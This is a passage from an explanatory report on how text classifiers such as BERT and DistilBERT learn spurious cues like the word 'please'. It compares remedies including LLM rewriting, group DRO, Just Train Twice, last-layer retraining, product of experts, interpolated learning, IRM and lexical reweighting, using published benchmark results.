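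Triples are also a poor format for studying politeness. "Could you please send another kettle?" might become "customer / wants / another kettle", which omits "could you" and "please". The politeness of the new sentence would then depend on the language model. Jin and colleagues warn that this loss of detail may create new spurious patterns.

### Rewriting every message

Another approach removes the cue by rewriting texts, both in training and when the classifier is in use. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Truth over Tricks* on 16 datasets for detecting misinformation. They first used Llama 3 to rewrite the texts so that a feature such as tone or word choice accompanied one label in the training data and the opposite label in the test data. They then used a language model to paraphrase each text, summarise its factual content or make its sentiment neutral.

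The table gives average accuracies for a small classifier on top of BERT. Without a planted cue, it scored 78.1%.

| Planted cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rewriting style | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
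| Young or old writer | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Male or female writer | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

Wan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 838%, but from starting accuracies below 10%. Even with the best remedy for the sentiment cue, BERT reached only 40.0% accuracy. The best remedy depended on the cue. Paraphrasing removed most of the effect of word choice but little of the effect of sentiment, presumably because a good paraphrase of an angry text is still angry. Paraphrasing might preserve politeness for the same reason, so a company would have to count the politeness markers after rewriting.

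In the last two rows, human raters could barely tell which kind of writer Llama 3 was imitating, and these cues did little damage. Rewriting lowered accuracy in these cases by 1.6 to 3.8 points, and Wan and colleagues suspect that it sometimes changed whether a text was true.

These results may not carry over fully to fine-tuning, because the researchers kept BERT's weights frozen and trained only the small classifier. Rewriting each incoming message with a language model would also remove much of DistilBERT's advantage in cost and privacy.

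### New cues and wrong labels

The misinformation trial also shows that a generator's own style can be a strong cue. In the generic rewriting row, Llama 3 was not told to change tone or sentiment, yet accuracy fell from 78.1% to 17.3%. The same could happen at the help desk if a language model wrote the 1,250 extra polite complaints. About 93% of the polite complaints would then come from the model, while customers' own messages with "please" would still be 100 complaints and 600 others. A classifier that detected the model's style could learn to associate machine-written politeness with complaints and go on treating customers' politeness as before.

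The company can reduce this risk by having the language model rewrite equal numbers of messages in both classes. It can also train a classifier to separate generated from original complaints, using equal numbers of each. Accuracy near 50% would mean the style is hard to detect. Hand-written edits need the same check, since BERT could often recognise Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews.

Rewriting a text can also make its label wrong. When people judged whether Wan and colleagues' rewritten texts were true, they agreed with the labels 91.2% of the time. Making a complaint polite is especially risky, because "I wondered whether the kettle might be replaced at some point" may no longer be a complaint. If a tenth of the 1,250 generated complaints were mislabelled, those 125 errors would outnumber the 100 genuine polite complaints in the archive. A reader who checked 200 of the generated messages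 would expect to find about 20 errors, enough to reveal the problem.

Generators may also change words that have nothing to do with the label. Bae and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film long and boring and expresses relief at the ending credits. The human editor made the review positive but kept "long" and "ending". GPT also made it positive, but changed those words to "short" and "beginning". If it did this often, a classifier could learn that short films are good. Joshi and He found a similar problem in hand-written edits, some of which strengthened a spurious cue.

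Many of these tests also measure the cue that the researchers treated. Stacey and Rei's overlap pairs raised accuracy on HANS, but that result is no evidence about negation. When distillation used only overlap pairs, ordinary accuracy fell by more than two points. To test whether augmentation has a wider effect, the help desk could balance "please" and "sorry" in the training data and then measure the flip rates for "thank you" and "could you", which it left alone. It should compare the result with a classifier trained on the same number of messages with "also" inserted, since random edits alone helped considerably in Bae and colleagues' trial. If only the flip rates for "please" and "sorry" fell, the classifier would have learned to ignore those two words but would still rely on other polite phrases.

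## Trials of reweighting and other changes to training

The help desk's archive contains 100 polite complaints, but in ordinary training the other 1,900 messages outweigh them. A company can change how much each existing message counts instead of adding texts, which avoids the wrong labels and new cues that generated text can introduce. Several of the methods need group labels, which record each message's class and whether it contains the cue. A program can add these labels for "please" with almost no effort, but a person would have to judge every message for politeness in general.

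### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that does worst:

minimise max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the n_g training examples in group g

In the help desk example, a classifier that uses only "please", with the best probabilities available from that word, has an average loss of 0.54. A classifier that gives both labels 50% for every message has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The "please" classifier is better on average loss, but its loss on polite complaints is −log(1/7), or 1.95, so it is worse on the group DRO objective. A network has to use the rest of the message to do better than both.

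This objective can still fail if a large network memorises the training data. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI until it classified almost every training example correctly, the loss was near zero in every group, leaving almost nothing for group DRO to correct. Worst-group test accuracy was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training. When they stopped training early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Tu and colleagues, by contrast, found that in ordinary training BERT needed more passes over the data than usual to learn from counterexamples. It is safest to choose the number of passes by worst-group accuracy on held-out messages.

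Results also depend on how the data is divided into groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested several ways of dividing four datasets, one of them a collection of online comments, and found that some raised worst-group accuracy while others lowered it. Politeness markers are hard to divide into groups because they occur together. Five markers and two labels make 2⁵ × 2 = 64 groups, many of which would be empty in a small archive.

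### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, look for likely counterexamples among a model's mistakes. Their method, JTT, trains a classifier briefly in the ordinary way and collects the set E of training examples that it gets wrong. It then trains a new classifier with the objective

minimise λ Σ loss (examples in E) + Σ loss (all other examples)

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. If brief training at the help desk produced exactly the one-word rule, E would contain the 100 polite complaints and the 400 other messages without "please". The weight then determines what "please" predicts:

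| Weight λ | Share of complaints, with "please" | Share of complaints, without "please" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 14% | 69% |
| 3.7 | 38% | 38% |
| 6 | 50% | 27% |

The word "please" stops predicting the label when λ is about 3.7, the square root of the word's odds ratio of 13.5. At λ = 6, the value Liu and colleagues selected for both of their text datasets, "please" would instead predict a complaint.

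They chose λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so JTT needs group labels for that set, though not for the training data. On photographs of birds, choosing the settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%. A small validation set can be enough, since validating on 119 labelled photographs gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%.

On CivilComments, JTT raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, apparently by giving nearly all toxic comments six times the usual weight rather than by finding comments that go against an identity cue. The published figures imply that the briefly trained model, whose errors JTT upweights, misclassified about 96% of toxic comments, whichever identity they mentioned, and at most about 1% of harmless ones, so it must have labelled nearly everything non-toxic. Balancing the two classes had already brought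 DistilBERT to 69.2%, and Liu and colleagues themselves note that class balancing works about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

JTT also needs a first model that makes enough mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their comparison because BERT's error rate, about 3%, was too low for the method to work.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes it, begins with ordinary fine-tuning. The developer then freezes the network and retrains only the classification head on a subset B with equal numbers from every group:

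minimise over W: (1/|B|) Σ loss(W cᵢ, yᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the frozen network's vector for text i and W is the head. At the help desk, B could hold at most 400 messages, 100 from each group. Training a head of 1,536 weights on them would be very quick, but 400 messages are few for that many weights. The method also depends on the frozen vectors containing enough information about the complaint itself.

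Messages the network has already memorised are poorly suited to retraining the head, because their vectors make the task look easier than it is. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, therefore trains the network on one part of the data and the head on another, and reports that this compares favourably with group DRO and JTT on images and text. In the help-desk data, however, an even split would leave only 50 polite complaints for each stage.

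Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether retraining has worked. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) varied the group proportions on CivilComments, MultiNLI and two photograph datasets. Average accuracy barely changed, even where worst-group accuracy changed substantially.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected more errors than last-layer retraining but took longer to train. This is probably because group DRO can change the whole network. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the minority examples but made the model less accurate on the majority.

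### Training beside a model of the cue

In a product of experts, the main classifier trains beside a model that uses only the cue. Multiplying their probabilities gives a joint prediction:

p(y) = p_cue(y) p_main(y) / Σₖ p_cue(k) p_main(k)

The loss is −log p(correct label), and the developer discards the cue model after training. Suppose the main classifier gives the correct label a 90% probability for each of two complaints, only one of which contains "please". The cue model gives the correct label 14% for the complaint with "please" and 69% for the other. The joint probabilities are then 60% and 95%, so the complaint with "please" has about eight times as large a gradient. Learning what "please" predicts also does little to reduce the loss, because the cue model already supplies that information.

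Product-of-experts training doesn't need group labels, but someone has to specify the cue or train a weak model that relies on it. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In a comparison in *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.5% but lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%. *DBR* takes its product-of-experts figures from earlier work.

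Li and colleagues' own method masks influential words in a text and penalises any difference between the predictions for the masked and original versions. It reached 68.6% on HANS with no loss on MultiNLI, but raised accuracy on PAWS from 33.5% to only 41.8%. A method that gives less weight to examples that are easy for a biased model reached 57.4% on PAWS, but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost six points.

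A help desk could apply the same penalty to "please" alone, which would be close to training directly for a low flip rate. The help desk should specify the word by hand, because Li and colleagues find influential words with integrated gradients, which missed many of the planted words in Filippova and Ebert's test.

### Interpolated learning

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, change the vectors instead of the weights. A small model, TinyBERT, first sorts the training examples into a majority that it classifies correctly and a minority that it gets wrong. During the training of the main model, each majority example is mixed with a random minority example of the same class:

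z = (1 − λ) f(x_majority) + λ f(x_minority)

Here f gives the network's vector for a text, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The label stays the same because both examples share it.

At the help desk, a blunt complaint would often be mixed with a polite one. Suppose one coordinate of the vector is 1 for messages with "please" and 0 for messages without it. The mixed complaint would have a value between 0 and 0.5 there. The absence of "please" would then be a less distinct sign of a complaint, but mixing wouldn't remove the cue.

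In the developers' trial, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, compared with 72.5% for group DRO. On PAWS it rose from 33.8% to 56.9%. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on both tasks. Accuracy on sentiment data from new sources rose from 87.2% to 90.1%, so the benefit extended beyond tests built around a known cue.

### Accuracy on CivilComments

Three trials allow a comparison on the same benchmark. Koh and colleagues used DistilBERT, while the other two used BERT.

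| Trial | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, DistilBERT | Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% | None |
| | Group DRO | about 88.4% | 70.0% | All training examples |
| Liu and colleagues, BERT | Ordinary | 92.6% | 57.4% | None |
| | JTT | 91.1% | 69.3% | Validation set |
| | Group DRO | 88.9% | 69.9% | All training examples |
| Korakakis and colleagues, BERT | Ordinary | 85.2% | 63.5% | None |
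| | Group DRO | 82.1% | 69.5% | All training examples |
| | JTT | 83.9% | 69.9% | Validation set |
| | Last-layer retraining | 83.7% | 69.8% | Balanced subset |
| | Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.6% | None, but the cue must be known |
| | Interpolated learning | 84.7% | 73.9% | None |

The average for DistilBERT with group DRO is inferred from Liu and colleagues' remark that their own average was half a point higher. Averages in the third trial are about seven points lower than in the second, so the methods should be compared only within a trial.

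The four older methods were within half a percentage point of one another in worst-group accuracy, which is less than the variation between training runs. Group DRO had the lowest average accuracy in both trials that included JTT. Based on these results, a company using DistilBERT could start with whichever method is easiest to run. Ravuru and Srivastava reported 71.8% for last-layer retraining with automatically discovered cues, which is consistent with this.

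Interpolated learning did better by four points, but that figure comes from its developers. On Amazon-WILDS, they report 55.2% for interpolated learning, 53.8% for ordinary training and 53.3% for group DRO, but these scores may not be comparable. The last two match the figures that Koh and colleagues published for DistilBERT, including the variation between runs. If they are the same results, interpolated learning was tested on a different model from the other two methods.

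Koh and colleagues report that group DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training on Amazon-WILDS. None of the test reviewers appear in the training data, so reweighting known groups cannot represent them directly.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no group labels, but it needs training data from at least two environments, such as departments, in which the cue predicts the label to different degrees. It looks for a classifier that is the best available in every environment at once. The usual practical version minimises

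Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ (dRᵉ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, f gives the classifier's raw scores, and w is a multiplier on those scores. If a classifier is overconfident in one department, multiplying its scores by less than 1 would reduce the loss there, so the derivative is not zero and the penalty applies.

Suppose that messages with "please" are non-complaints 70% of the time in one department and 90% in another. A classifier that uses only the word and predicts an 80% chance of a non-complaint in both departments has derivatives of 0.14 and −0.14 on these messages. With λ = 100, the penalty is 3.8, while using the word reduces the summed loss by only 0.39. A classifier that predicts 50% everywhere has no penalty. If the share of non-complaints were 80% in both departments, using the word would also carry no penalty, so IRM would not discourage it.

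Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM with DistilBERT. They kept the network frozen and trained only a linear head. Their cues arose in three ways, which correspond to the causal structures that Veitch and colleagues distinguish:

- **The label produces the cue.** The researchers inserted words such as "sun" or "moon" according to the label.
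- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- **Selection.** The researchers inserted nothing but filtered the texts, so that, for example, most helpful book reviews had high star ratings.

The strength of the cue differed between two training environments, and the test data reversed it. The table gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRM:

| Origin of the cue | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
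|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM reduced reliance on the cue in all nine cases. On data with the same pattern as the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training, because it relied less on a cue that still predicted the label there.

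Grunenwald and colleagues also used short biographies, in which gender and profession are naturally associated, and strengthened the association by resampling. Average accuracy on data with the association reversed rose from 43.4% to 78.8% over ten pairs of professions. Ordinary training did worst on similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, where the rest of the text is less useful for telling them apart. Lovering and colleagues' account of extractability predicts this pattern.

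The penalty needs more care when the cue carries meaning from pre-training. Grunenwald and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews, following Eshuijs and colleagues, and obtained these accuracies:

| Name in the test review | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None planted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

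By these figures, IRM is the better choice for reviews with a planted name only if the name is misleading in more than about 60% of them. A weaker penalty of λ = 10 gave slightly higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but left most of the model's reliance on the names in place.

The strong penalty also overcorrected on positive reviews, where a misleading name raised accuracy by 5.1 points. On negative reviews, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. Judging by the average alone, a drop of 4.9 points, the names would seem to have almost no effect. For the same reason, a help desk should measure the effect of "please" separately for complaints and other messages.

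These results come from a frozen network, so they may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning. When Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT with IRM, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose to 66.3%, but they attribute the gain to their program oversampling a minority group. On Amazon-WILDS, IRM scored 52.4%, below ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the classes balanced in every environment. If the label causes the text and one department receives more complaints, the best classifier differs between departments, and IRM's penalty can push training away from it.

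### Reweighting thousands of words

A company that doesn't know which words are spurious might try to balance them all. Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, gave each training example a weight qᵢ, chosen so that every common word would be equally associated with every label:

Σ qᵢ (examples with word j and label y) / Σ qᵢ (examples with word j) = 1 / (number of labels)

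No set of weights satisfies this exactly for thousands of words, so they minimised the squared differences. They used question pairs from QQP, sentence pairs from SNLI, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives the average distance from balance in percentage points. The word-pair columns cover 200 random pairs of adjacent words, which the procedure did not try to balance.

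| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

On MultiNLI, the procedure made even single words less balanced, so the researchers did not train models on it.

Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the weighted data and tested whether it was more accurate on examples where a word had its usual label than on those where it had another. It was still more accurate on SNLI and QQP, with p-values no higher than 0.000012. On QNLI, the evidence of bias had been weak before reweighting and disappeared afterward. Networks without pre-training were biased on all three datasets, so pre-training cannot be the only source of bias. On QQP, the p-value for these networks fell from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶² after reweighting,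 which is stronger evidence of bias, although Serrano and colleagues write that the networks' p-values rose.

One explanation is that the models learned the old associations through word pairs, just as "could you please" can predict the label when "please" alone is balanced. Another is that the training data has too little variety among counterexamples. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Balancing the word exactly would require giving each of those 13 about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and a large network could memorise them.

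The study establishes that a bias remained, but not how large it was, because p-values depend on test set size as well as effect size. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the examples with unusual labels may also be harder or more often mislabelled, so some of the difference in accuracy might persist in a model that ignored the words. An insertion test would have separated these possibilities.

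### Reweighting or new data

Reweighting is preferable when the archive already contains enough varied, correctly labelled counterexamples. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives a rough idea of what is enough:

effective size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If the help desk weights its four groups equally, an average over its 2,000 messages is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 1,050. With only 10 polite complaints and 990 blunt ones, the equivalent number would be about 150. Adding 90 hand-edited polite complaints would bring it back to about 1,050 and cost less than $60 at Kaushik and colleagues' rate. The formula doesn't measure the accuracy of a fine-tuned network, but it shows why adding a few new examples can help more than putting a large weight on a few old ones.

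The company also needs new data when the other department has products or complaints that the archive lacks. If the counterexamples exist and "please" is the known problem, last-layer retraining is a sensible first trial because it is quick and leaves the original network intact. The company can then repeat the insertion test and pay for new messages only if the flip rate is still too high.

None of these trials compares group DRO, JTT or last-layer retraining with an equally expensive set of new counterexamples. Stacey and Rei come closest. They found that repeating misclassified training pairs, a simple form of reweighting, did about as well on HANS as adding generated pairs.
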